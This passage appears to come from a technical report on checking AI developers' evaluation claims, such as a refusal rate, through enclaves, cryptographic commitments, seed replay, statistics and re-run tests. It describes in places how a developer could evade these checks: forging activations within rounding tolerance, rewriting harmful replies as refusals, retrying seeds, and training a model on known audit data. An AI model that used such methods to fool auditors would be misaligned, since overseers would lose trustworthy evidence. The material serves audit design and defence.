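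A language model computes in layers. Each layer takes in a long list of numbers, called *activations*, combines them using its own weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The last layer scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program picks one and repeats the computation for the next token. If the developer commits to the activations as well as the reply, an auditor can have one part of the computation checked without seeing the rest. An enclave can rerun that part, or the developer can either reveal the few numbers that went into it or supply a mathematical proof that it is correct.

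### Replaying a block inside an enclave

An enclave can hold the weights without revealing them to the auditor, but a large model does not fit in one. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used hardware that limited an enclave to 16 GB of memory. The weights of a 14-billion-parameter model take up 28 GB at two bytes each, and training needs several times that. The only model they could train entirely inside an enclave was a small image classifier, and training it took 211 seconds instead of 7.

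Their system, AFTUNE, trains on ordinary chips and uses the enclave only afterwards, for a small part of the work at a time. It divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers over a few consecutive steps. A model with 32 layers trained for 128 steps, in blocks of four layers by eight steps, gives a grid of 128 blocks. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the base model before it signs any contract, and the client hashes its own training data.
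2. During training, the provider saves the activations and gradients that cross the edges of each block, and the weights and optimizer state at the block's start and end. It sends the client their hashes.
3. After the last step, the client picks the blocks to check.
4. The enclave loads a chosen block's weights and inputs, compares them with the hashes, recomputes the block, and compares the result with the output the provider recorded.
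5. The client receives only a pass or a fail, with a signature showing which program produced it.

The hashes are useful even though the suspected provider computed them. Each block's output is the next block's input, and the provider saves and hashes those numbers only once for both blocks, so altering them makes at least one of the two blocks wrong. To get from the genuine base model and the client's own data to a false final model, the provider must falsify the computation inside some block, and the enclave will detect this if the client picks that block.

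Jin and colleagues measured the costs on two language models, per 2,048 training examples.

| Model | Block (layers × steps) | Extra training time | Storage | Preparing a block | Checking a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 7.3 s | 21.0 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 15.1 s | 48.2 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 24.5 s | 76.2 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 13.0 s | 29.8 s |
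| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 28.0 s | 77.5 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 39.8 s | 122.1 s |

Larger blocks have fewer edges to save and hash, so they slow training less but take longer to check. Checking is slow because the enclave runs on an ordinary processor. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 63 seconds without any recording, and checking one middle-sized block took 48 seconds. A single enclave would need nearly two hours to check all the blocks, although several enclaves can share the work because each block can be checked on its own. Storage is probably the bigger obstacle. Recording training on 2,048 examples took 146 GB, so one pass through 16,000 examples would need over a terabyte. The figures in the table are also for a simple optimizer. With AdamW, which keeps two extra numbers for every weight, the middle setting on the smaller model added 33% to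 training time and used 207 GB of storage.

Recording a refusal test takes much less time and storage, because answering a request involves no gradients and doesn't change the weights. Recording in blocks of four layers slowed the 8-billion-parameter model by 4% and took 0.84 MB per request, and a check took 12.5 seconds. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7%, 0.88 MB and 27 seconds. At either rate, 2,000 requests would need less than 2 GB, though long replies would need more.

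The client learns nothing about the blocks it doesn't pick, which matters a good deal for a refusal test. If the developer ran a different model, nearly every block behind a reply is false, so checking one per reply is enough. But the developer could also run the right model and alter the activations at a single point, making only one of the eight blocks false. An auditor who checks one random block in each of 100 replies then has about a 22% chance of catching any of the 40 false records, instead of 87%. Having the enclave check all eight blocks of every sampled reply would be better. At 12.5 seconds per block, this would take under three hours for 100 replies.

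In training, spot-checks are also weak against a provider that tampers with the weights only once. Jin and colleagues calculate that a client who checks half of all blocks has only a 50% chance of finding a change made in a single step to 10% of the weights. Poisoned data is easier to find because it has to enter through the blocks that read the training examples. If a tenth of the examples are poisoned, checking a tenth of those input blocks has a 97.8% chance of finding at least one, compared with 35.9% for checking a fifth of all blocks at random.

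### Opening a few entries of the computation

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the verifier do a little of the arithmetic so that it doesn't have to trust an enclave. Someone first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which the method assumes is correct. For each request, the prover commits to every activation in a Merkle tree and sends the root with its answer. After receiving the root, the verifier sends a random number that selects a path through the network from the output back to the input.

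The path starts at one output value. Each activation is a weighted sum of activations in the layer before it, passed through a fixed function φ:

aⱼ = φ( Σ wᵢⱼ · aᵢ )

The prover opens the value aⱼ, the inputs aᵢ and the weights wᵢⱼ, and the verifier recomputes the sum. Suppose φ replaces negative numbers with zero, the inputs are 2, 1 and 4, and the weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.25. The sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so a prover that committed to 1.3 fails. The verifier then picks one of the inputs at random and checks it the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the request. This path ties the answer to the request, which the prover can't change. Anchuri and colleagues found that two models tend to differ mainly in their later layers, so if the verifier used the simpler method of checking random activations in isolation, a check in an early layer could easily pass.

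On Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.4 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM, which proves the whole computation in zero knowledge, took 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to verify it. The faster method has a larger proof, about 3.4 MB against 183 kB, and gives up some secrecy because the prover reveals the opened weights and activations as they are. Each path opens roughly 800,000 of the 7 billion weights, so opening one path for each of 100 sampled records would reveal up to about 1% of the model. Some developers might accept that once, but few would accept it every month.

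The method is good at detecting a prover that ran the wrong model but recorded its activations honestly. Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base version. The two versions' weights differ by about 5% on average. The gap between the recorded and recomputed activations averaged 0.013 in the first block of layers and 0.267 in the last, whereas the correct model would give zero. The researchers also tried to forge activations that would fit the committed weights, but across about 3.5 million paths, the closest forgery was off by 0.373.

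A prover that changes very little is much harder to catch. If it falsifies one activation in a layer of N, a random path has only a 1/N chance of passing through it, and the layers of Llama-2-7B are 4,096 wide. Each path opens one activation per layer, so a verifier that wanted a 95% chance of finding the false one would have to open about 95% of the layer together with its weights, which would defeat the purpose of keeping them hidden. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem. They suggest proving the chosen path in zero knowledge, which would hide the weights but would not raise the 1/N chance of detection.

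In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) choose the openings more deliberately. Their verifier has too little computing power to run the model but does have the weights, so in the refusal test it would have to be someone the developer trusts, such as a public testing body. The prover commits to the activations using a polynomial that passes through all of them, which allows very short proofs for single entries. The verifier ranks the layers by a statistic of their weights that predicts how strongly each layer affects the output. It then asks for entries from the highest-ranked layers and recomputes them.

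For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that took 10.2 seconds to answer, this added 98.6 milliseconds (0.97%) for the prover and 12 milliseconds (0.12%) for the verifier. It detected 96% of the attacks tested, compared with 83% for TOPLOC, an earlier method that compares only the last layer's activations and requires the verifier to rerun the model. Results on three newer models were similar, with detection rates between 94.9% and 96.3%.

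Ranking the layers creates the same difficulty as ranking the records. When the prover knew the policy, a verifier that always checked the top-ranked layers missed 4% of the attacks that changed the output, but it missed every deviation in the other layers. A verifier that chose at random missed 20% of all deviations and 11% of those that changed the output. Baser and colleagues recommend mixing the two. Their method also can't catch an error smaller than the tolerance or one in a layer the verifier never selects. It also requires whoever sets up the commitment scheme to do so honestly.

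### Proving selected layers

A zero-knowledge proof of the whole computation would check every part, but producing one still takes too long. zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and a reply requires one pass per token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token reply.

In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) reduce the work by proving only part of the computation. They divide a model's run into chunks, and the prover commits to the activations at every boundary between chunks. The verifier then picks a few chunks at random, and the prover supplies proofs for those and for the first and last chunks, which tie the computation to the request and the answer.

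The proofs resemble a method that the mathematician Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 for checking a large multiplication without repeating it. To test whether Y = W · X for large tables of numbers Y, W and X, the checker chooses a random row of numbers r and compares r · Y with (r · W) · X. This takes far less arithmetic than the full multiplication, and a wrong Y almost always fails. The proof system applies a similar idea to committed tables, so the verifier doesn't need to hold W.

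Lim and Yong timed proofs of different lengths on one run of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The last column gives the chance that the random draw includes one particular false chunk that lies between the two ends.

| Chunks proved, of 47 | Sealing and proving | Verifying | Proof size | Chance of covering one false chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the ends only) | 62.5 s | 0.9 s | 75.5 KiB | 0% |
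| 4 | 159.1 s | 1.5 s | 1.25 MiB | 4.4% |
| 7 | 276.8 s | 1.7 s | 1.77 MiB | 11.1% |
| 12 | 324.7 s | 3.7 s | 5.08 MiB | 22.2% |
| 47 | 1,256.1 s | 17.7 s | 25.98 MiB | 100% |

Sampling seven chunks takes 22% of the time of a full proof but, if only one chunk is false, has only an 11% chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore inefficient against a developer that has falsified one step, but it makes more sense against one that swapped in a smaller model, which would make most chunks false.

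The largest run, on Llama-2-70B, proved five of 163 chunks. The proof took 21 minutes, and a verifier without the weights checked it in 46 seconds. But the model also had to run in a special whole-number form, which took 13.5 hours for a text of at most eight tokens. If one chunk was false, the proof had a 3 in 161 chance (1.9%) of covering it, so an auditor would need 160 independent audits of the same falsehood to have a 95% chance of finding it. Lim and Yong's method can also pack several requests into one proof. On TinyLlama, this reduced the proving time from 99 seconds for a single request to about 15 seconds per request for twelve. However, all twelve requests then share one draw of chunks, so a false chunk outside that draw goes unchecked in all of them.

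The proof covers only the whole-number version of the model, which can behave differently from the original. On 334,705 positions in a standard set of texts, the converted TinyLlama and the original chose the same next token 85% of the time. A developer that ran its refusal test on the original model could not prove those replies this way. It would have to test the converted model, which would differ slightly from the one customers use.

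The proofs are also not yet zero-knowledge, because Lim and Yong did not add the masking that would prevent a proof from leaking information about the weights. They used test parameters that would let whoever generated the parameters forge proofs. Both work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the method. For a test of thousands of full-length replies from a large model, only the enclave, of these methods, now looks practical for checking every step of a sampled reply while hiding the weights.

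### How close is close enough

AFTUNE, the opened paths and TensorCommitments all compare a recomputed number with a recorded one, but two computers often get different numbers even when nobody cheats. Computers round every result, so the order of addition matters. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. A model adds thousands of numbers for each activation, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can decide between two nearly tied tokens, and the replies then differ from that point on. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with the random choice of tokens switched off, produced 80 different replies in 1,000 runs of the same request.

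Special settings can remove these differences, as they do in ReplayAudit, but only if both sides use the same kind of chip and software. An enclave on an ordinary processor can't reproduce a graphics chip's rounding exactly. AFTUNE therefore accepts a block if

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ τ

where y is the recorded list of activations, ŷ is the recomputed list, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares, and τ is the tolerance. If τ is too small, honest developers will fail. If it is too large, a dishonest one can hide changes inside it.

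Jin and colleagues measured how much room there is to cheat by searching for the smallest changes to the activations, spread over all the block edges, that would make a model give a different answer. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits, many of these changes were no larger than the ordinary difference between two machines, so no tolerance could reliably separate honest from dishonest records. In float32, which keeps about seven digits, the ordinary differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, well below the smallest successful attack in every setting tested. For training, bfloat16 was precise enough, because an attacker had to change the weights by far more than the rounding error to plant a backdoor.

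They add that a provider answering live requests would rarely have time to compute such an attack. In a refusal test, however, the developer can spend a week adjusting the activations behind 40 replies before it seals the file. The specification should therefore require float32 for test records, even if the model later runs in a smaller format for customers. In that case, the auditor will have to accept that the test measures a slightly different system from the one customers use.

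A tight tolerance on every block doesn't guarantee a correct final answer. Lim and Yong cite Or Zamir (2026), who built networks in which small deviations, each within its layer's tolerance, together steer the final result. Zamir designed those networks for this purpose, and it is unclear how far the problem affects ordinary models.

### A delegate who holds the weights

If the developer trusts a delegate, such as a government institute, with the weights, the delegate can check the text of the replies directly. DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, does this despite rounding. When a model writes with some randomness, the program adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator. A delegate that knows the seed can regenerate the noise, so only rounding should make its choices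 differ from the developer's. In their tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three candidates.

The delegate measures how far each recorded token fell short of its own choice:

margin = (score + noise of the delegate's token) − (score + noise of the recorded token)

Suppose the delegate's totals are 5.02 for "Sorry", 5.01 for "I" and 3.00 for "Sure". If the record has "I", its margin below the highest total is 0.01, which rounding explains, but the margin of 2.02 for "Sure" would need another explanation. The delegate averages the margins over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs. With 300 tokens, this distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999. The delegate can feed a finished reply into the model all at once, which is typically three to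 five times faster than generating it token by token.

The threshold has to allow for every set-up that both sides accept as honest, and each added set-up makes the check less sensitive. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two types of graphics chip for one Qwen3 model, they could no longer easily detect a small increase in the randomness setting, from 1.0 to 1.1. This gives a developer a reason to ask for a long list of acceptable hardware and an auditor a reason to keep it short.

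The seed also helps detect rewritten replies. A developer could write a refusal by hand, run the real model over the text, and record activations that match it perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a record shows only that the text and the activations belong together. The check must also cover how the program picked each token. Lim and Yong's proof covers this for a model that always takes the highest-scoring token, and DiFR covers it for a model that uses randomness. The two sides should fix the seeds before the test. Otherwise, the developer could try different seeds until the model refuses, which would take only two tries on average for a request it refuses half the time.

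A delegate and a developer may still disagree about a reply. Anchuri and colleagues describe how an outsider can settle the dispute if at least one of the two is honest. Both sides commit to all their intermediate results and compare the ones at the midpoint. If these match, the disagreement is in the second half; if not, it is in the first. They keep halving until a single step remains, and the outsider recomputes only that step. This takes eight rounds for the 192 intermediate tables that Anchuri and colleagues recorded for Llama-2-7B.

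### When only the meaning can be compared

Many AI systems are chains of model calls, searches and other tools, often run through a commercial service that does not let customers fix a seed. Repeating a step may then produce different wording each time, so a checker can only test whether the answers mean roughly the same thing. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested such a check on a small question-answering system. The checker repeats the step k times, uses a small language model to measure how far each new answer is in meaning from the recorded one, and accepts the record if the median distance is below a threshold.

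The test used 30 questions, with three answers to each. Alimoğlu set the threshold at 0.608 using half of the questions and tried it on the other half. It accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs of answers and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions, which are easy to tell apart. When the false record was instead a fabricated answer to the same question, 27 of 29 fabrications passed, even with five repetitions.

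More repetitions don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of a distance that is already below the threshold. Alimoğlu got better results by setting a separate threshold for each record based on how much its repeated answers varied, so that steps with more consistent answers got stricter thresholds. This caught 19 of the 29 fabrications, against 9 for the best single threshold, and neither approach rejected any honest records. It needed five repetitions, since with three it wrongly rejected 3 of 15 honest records. Against an attacker who knew the method, it caught 11 of 15. These are small samples from one system, but the reasoning should hold generally. Checking more records doesn't help either, because a false record that falls within the threshold still passes.

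### False alarms across 143 checks

The 143 checks that give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 40 false records also give an honest developer 143 chances to fail. Suppose the developer is honest, and each check wrongly fails with a probability of 1 in 45, the rate at which Alimoğlu's first threshold rejected honest pairs. The chance that all 143 pass is

(44/45)^143 ≈ 0.04

so the honest developer has a 96% chance of at least one failure, and should expect about three. The rate itself is uncertain, because the one rejection came from only 15 separate questions. Alimoğlu gives a range of 1.2% to 29.8% for the share of questions affected. Even at 1.2% per check, an honest developer would fail at least once 82% of the time.

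The auditor could allow a few failures, but it would have to accept up to six to keep the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest file below 5%. A file with 40 false records would produce about six failures on average, three from false records and three by accident, so it would often stay within the limit. With the same 143 checks, this tolerance would cut the auditor's chance of catching the developer from 95% to 39%.

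A second check of each failed record works better if the two checks fail independently. An honest record would then fail both with a probability of 1 in 2,025, and the chance of any such failure among 143 records would be about 7%. Repeating the same check may not make the failures independent. An oddly worded request that caused the first failure will probably cause the second, and differences between computers can also cause both. In an early run, Alimoğlu found two honest answers to one question that scored 0.95 apart, far beyond the threshold, because the program had picked up settings from the computer it ran on. A failed record should be rechecked with a more exact method, such as a replay in float32 or on the developer's original type of chip.

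Ideally, the first check would be accurate enough to make this rare. For an honest developer to pass all 143 checks 95% of the time, each check can wrongly fail only about once in 2,800 times. Comparing float32 activations may well be that accurate, since honest differences were far smaller than those caused by attacks in AFTUNE's tests, but 45 comparisons are too few to establish such a rate. Being 95% confident of it would require about 8,400 honest comparisons without a failure. The developer and the auditor would have to run these before the test, on every type of machine they intend to accept.

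## Repeating a certification test

The auditor in the example can repeat the test instead of checking the developer's records. Suppose it sends the model 400 new harmful requests. If the developer's 97% is right, the model should give harmful help about 12 times, but the auditor counts 20.

### When to repeat the test

The simplest reason to repeat a test is that the records are missing, as they were for most of the evaluations Qin and Tong tried to reconstruct.

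The developer may also have changed the system by releasing new weights, rewriting the system prompt, adding a filter (a separate program that blocks some requests or replies) or modifying the harness. The old records can then be accurate but describe a system that nobody uses any more.

The auditor may also want to know whether the result holds on new inputs. Two thousand genuine records show only how the model handled those 2,000 requests, and customers will send different ones.

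Because a different result can have innocent causes, most of the procedure consists of removing them beforehand.

### The procedure

1. The developer commits to the model version, system prompt and filters before the auditor chooses any requests.
2. The auditor draws new requests from the same population as the old ones.
3. It matches the original settings, and tests its own set-up on a result that nobody disputes.
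4. The two sides write down the pass rule.
5. The auditor runs the test and scores the replies.
6. It compares the count with the rule, and looks for the cause of any gap.

A repeated test can give a different failure rate because the mix of requests has changed, even if the model is the same and the records are honest. Suppose a model fails 12% of the time on requests about computer hacking and 2% of the time on everything else. If a tenth of the requests in the original test concern hacking, the overall failure rate is 3%. If three-tenths of the requests in the new test do, the rate is 5%. The auditor should keep each category's share the same in both tests, or at least report the categories separately.

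When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, it used the developer's recommended settings and first reproduced the developer's scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, to rule out configuration errors. A match shows that the auditor is running the model properly, but it is weak evidence that the developer reported its other scores honestly.

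The pass rule should specify the number of requests, the number of failures allowed, what counts as a refusal, how to treat requests that time out, and how many attempts the developer gets. There is little official guidance. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover refusal testing.

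It would be sensible to mix the new replies with some of the old ones, if those are still available, and have the graders score them without knowing which are which. A grader who has become stricter since the first test will then be stricter on both.

### Twenty failures instead of twelve

If the model fails on 3% of requests, the number of failures in 400 has a standard deviation of

√(400 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 3.4

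which gives the measured rate a standard error of 0.85 percentage points. Twenty failures is 2.3 standard deviations above the expected 12. The normal curve puts the chance of a count that high at just under 1%, but counts of rare events have a longer upper tail than the normal curve, so the auditor should add up the exact probabilities:

P(20 or more) = Σ C(400, k) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 20 to 400, ≈ 0.020

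A model that really refuses 97% of such requests would do at least this badly in about one test in 51. If the two sides had agreed on a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, a model would fail if it did not refuse 19 or more requests, so this model would fail.

Twenty failures are about ten times as probable if the true refusal rate is 95% as they are if it is 97%. An auditor who had thought 97% nine times as likely as 95% should now consider the two rates about equally likely, so the result doesn't by itself make it 98% likely that the claim is false. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is also wide, from about 3.1% to 7.6%.

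The calculation so far treats the 97% as exact, but it came from a sample of 2,000 requests with 60 reported failures, so it has a standard error of 0.38 percentage points. To allow for this, the auditor can pool the two tests, which gives 80 failures in 2,400 requests, and calculate the probability that 20 or more of the 80 would fall among the 400 new requests by chance. This probability is 3.5%. The first calculation is right if the developer promised customers a refusal rate of at least 97%, but the second is fairer if the developer said only that it had measured 97%.

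Four hundred requests are too few in any case, because a model with a true refusal rate of 95% fails only 62% of the time under the 19-failure rule. The table shows roughly how many fresh requests the auditor needs to detect the two-point gap while keeping the chance of failing an honest developer at 5%.

| Chance of detecting the gap | Requests, if the 97% is exact | Requests, if the 97% comes from 2,000 requests |
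|---|---|---|
| 80% | 540 | 800 |
| 90% | 785 | 1,380 |
| 95% | 1,020 | 2,160 |

Spot-checking sealed records needed 143 checks for a 95% chance, so the auditor pays heavily for doing without the records.

These figures assume that the requests are independent, but they often aren't, because test authors tend to write one request and then vary it. If the 400 requests are really 100 ideas in four versions each, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 160 independent requests. Eight failures in 160 is the same 5% rate, but a model with a true pass rate of 97% would do that badly 11% of the time. NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate such effects from the data, and illustrates them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. A simpler remedy is to use more ideas and fewer versions of each.

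The number of attempts matters as much as the number of requests. A 95% model passes the 400-request test 38% of the time, so a developer allowed three tries, each with new requests, would pass at least once 76% of the time. The auditor, conversely, may be tempted to keep adding requests until the count looks bad.

### Fresh requests and old ones

If the auditor has the original 2,000 requests, it can also send those again, which tests the old records better than sending fresh requests does. A model that answers with some randomness will answer some borderline requests differently the second time, but if the records are accurate and the system is unchanged, about as many requests should move from refusal to help as from help to refusal. Suppose 25 would normally move each way. If the developer rewrote 40 harmful replies as refusals, and the model gives harmful help on those requests again,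 about 65 requests will move from refusal to help and about 25 the other way, a difference that would very rarely occur by chance.

Old requests are a bad test of whether the result holds elsewhere, because the developer has seen them. Running both old and new requests helps to explain a result that differs from the original. Suppose the original failure rate was 3%. A rate of 5% on both sets would cast doubt on the records, or mean that the model has changed. If the rate is 3% on the old requests and 5% on the new ones, the new requests may be harder, or the developer may have trained the model on the old ones.

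The second possibility defeats even a mathematically sound check. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) examines schemes in which a provider proves in zero knowledge that its secret model is accurate or fair on an auditor's dataset. The provider commits to the model and gives a sound proof, but the proof covers only that dataset. In the study, a model passed an audit with over 99% accuracy and then scored below 30% on fresh samples from the same population.

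The attack works if the provider sees the audit data before it commits to a model. The provider can then choose training data that make the model behave well on the audit cases and differently everywhere else. The training itself follows the rules, so a proof of this would also pass. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer whose model judges the auditor's cases correctly and rejects nearly all other claims.

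The researchers tested the attacks on six public datasets, mostly with decision trees, which classify a case by a series of yes-or-no questions. The audit sets held 1,000 cases, or 500 for the smallest dataset. On three of the datasets, the researchers also built models that treated men and women almost equally in the audit and almost as unequally as possible outside it. The attacks still worked when the provider knew only part of the audit data. Standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data regularly detected no problem.

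The 30% figure comes from two-way decisions, where a coin toss would score about 50%, so a model that scores below 30% has learned to give wrong answers. A developer that wants to sell a useful chatbot has no reason to go that far. The paper's evidence for neural networks is also preliminary, and it includes no language models or refusal tests. The order of events still matters for chatbots, because a developer that knows the 2,000 requests beforehand can train its model to refuse them, however the model responds to others.

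Luck and colleagues then examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Confidential-PROFITT and P2NIA, which certify fairness, let the provider supply the data for the check. Confidential-DPproof certifies that training protected the privacy of the people in the data, but the provider chooses that data and can undermine the guarantee without knowing anything about the audit. The other three are zkCNN, ezDPS and a decision-tree scheme by Zhang and colleagues. They certify accuracy, and their papers suggest using public datasets, which a provider could study beforehand.

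Three schemes resisted the attack. In the one by Kang and colleagues, the provider commits to its model before the client reveals the test set. FairProof issues a separate certificate for each customer's case, and OATH keeps checking real customers' queries after the model is in service. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in the vulnerable schemes is not broken, but the schemes prove less than a customer would assume.

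The remedy is to make the test data independent of the model. The provider commits to the model, the auditor then draws fresh data, and the provider proves its result on those. Luck and colleagues show what such a proof guarantees. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate, n the number of fresh cases and δ a margin. The auditor accepts if the measured error is at most t + δ. Then a model with a true error of at most t passes, and one with a true error above t + 2δ fails, each except with probability at most

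2 · e^(−2nδ²)

With 40,000 cases and a margin δ of one percentage point, the error probability is below 0.1%. For the refusal test, t would be 3% and t + 2δ would be 5%, so the formula gives a sample size of nearly 40,000 requests. The auditor needs far fewer, because the formula holds for any error rate, and rates near zero vary much less from sample to sample than rates near 50%. An exact binomial test with the same 0.1% error probabilities takes fewer than 4,000 requests.

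Using fresh data for each audit makes audits more laborious. The provider usually sees the data during an audit, so the auditor has to collect new data for the next one. Luck and colleagues suggest hiding the data with further cryptography, or auditing continuously on customers' queries. Unless the test runs inside an enclave, an auditor who tests a model through the developer's own service has the same problem, because the 400 requests arrive on the developer's computers. Fresh data also don't stop a developer from recognising the auditor's requests as they arrive and answering them with a more cautious model.

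PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that withholds its test data from models until they are tested. NIST is starting with models that interpret images as well as text.

### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 with a score of over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark, later ran its own test of o3 and got about 10%. Chance can't explain this gap of 15 points, which is about four standard errors given the 180 problems in one version of the test and the 290 in the next.

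OpenAI's test differed from Epoch AI's in several ways. Gülen (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief research officer had attributed the 25% score to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did far more computation per problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold and that it ran an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The model may have differed too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning test, found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview.

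The headline could mislead readers without any false record, and it did so mainly because they took the result of an expensive set-up for that of the product. Gülen notes that OpenAI's published results included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's 10%. By Luck and colleagues' standard, the test data were also not independent of the developer. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the test and has exclusive access to some of them, though nothing suggests that it trained o3 on them.

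Smaller differences in set-up can also move a score by more than the two points at issue in the example. The first three rows below come from Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* and the last from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*.

| What changed | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording and randomness setting | GPQA-Diamond | Scores from 74% to 80%, within the range of chance |
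| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Interface used to reach the model | tau-bench (customer service) | 23 points, by the developer MiniMax's own account |
| Memory and processor limits | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 6 points |

Anthropic concludes that a gap of less than 3 points on a coding-agent leaderboard deserves scepticism unless the models were tested in matching configurations. A refusal test is simpler because the model only has to write a reply. Its result therefore depends much less on scaffolds and memory limits, and more on system prompts, filters and scoring rules.

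Lost replies can change the result of any test. Epoch AI once scored the model Grok 4 on 48 problems while network errors affected 8 of them, and it generally marked such cases as wrong. In the refusal re-run, counting eight timeouts as failures would raise the number of failures from 12 to 20, so the auditor should check for lost replies before looking for fraud.

Developers' scores often hold up when someone else repeats the test. Epoch AI compared the published GPQA-Diamond scores of eight leading models with its own runs and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. But its standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so the comparison would have missed a two-point inflation in any single model's score. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers, and these averaged 1.1 points above Epoch AI's, a difference of about one standard error that could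 easily be chance. The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations on this benchmark, but it can't settle a dispute like the one in the example.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that an outside auditor run both a company's preferred setup and a standard one, and publish both scores. For o3, the auditor would have published the 25% and 10% scores together from the start.

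### Mistakes in the auditor's own test

The auditor's program can also have errors, which may not show in the final number. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, looked for such errors in their own audit of five safety benchmarks and found five kinds. To test whether the benchmarks measure what they should, they had edited the questions and checked whether two small language models' scores changed only when they should.

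| Failure | What happened to Li and colleagues | A similar error in the refusal re-run |
|---|---|---|
| A change that never reaches the model | One type of edit had no effect on any prompt in two benchmarks, because the scoring program built its own prompts | The auditor updates the system prompt in a file that the program doesn't read |
| Faulty reading of answers | A text-matching rule could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the others wrong | A rule that looks for "I can't" misses politer refusals |
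| Scoring that departs from the benchmark's rules | A model got 99% for what looked like fairness, because the program treated the stereotyped sentence as the right answer | The program swaps "refused" and "complied" |
| Wrong error bars | The program treated original and edited versions of a question as unrelated | The auditor ignores that old and new replies answer the same request |
| Misread result | A score that didn't move could mean a fair model or one that was guessing | A high refusal rate could come from a model that refuses harmless requests too |

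They introduced one of the scoring errors while repairing something else. The new code looked for two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely next tokens and usually found neither, so it used a default, which made the edits appear to have exactly zero effect. They noticed the error only because they inspected the underlying probabilities after the repair.

Li and colleagues propose six requirements that a result should meet before anyone relies on it:

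- The edits reach the scorer, and the program can read at least 95% of the answers.
- The original score is clearly better than guessing.
- The measured changes are large enough to compare.
- The error bars respect the pairing.
- The report states whether a good model's score should move.
- Every repair comes with a test and an inspection of the raw output.

None of the study's ten combinations of model and benchmark qualified as confirmed. Three were ineligible, three used scoring methods that nobody had validated, two failed a numerical requirement and two were exploratory. However, no combination could have qualified, because the researchers had not fully implemented the last two requirements. The study is also a single case, in which the three researchers examined their own code, but it shows that these errors occur in practice and can produce believable numbers.

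One of the unvalidated methods was a list of ten text patterns for recognising refusals, a tool an auditor might use on 400 replies. With only 20 failures, the auditor can read every one before making an accusation. It should also read a sample of the replies marked as refusals, since errors there would hide failures. Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a log of every error they found, including the wrong number and how much the correction changed it.

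### When a certificate lapses

The o3 preview's scores were a poor guide to how the released o3 performed, even though the two shared a name. A certificate should therefore list the exact version, system prompt, filters and settings it covers, and lapse when the developer changes any of them.

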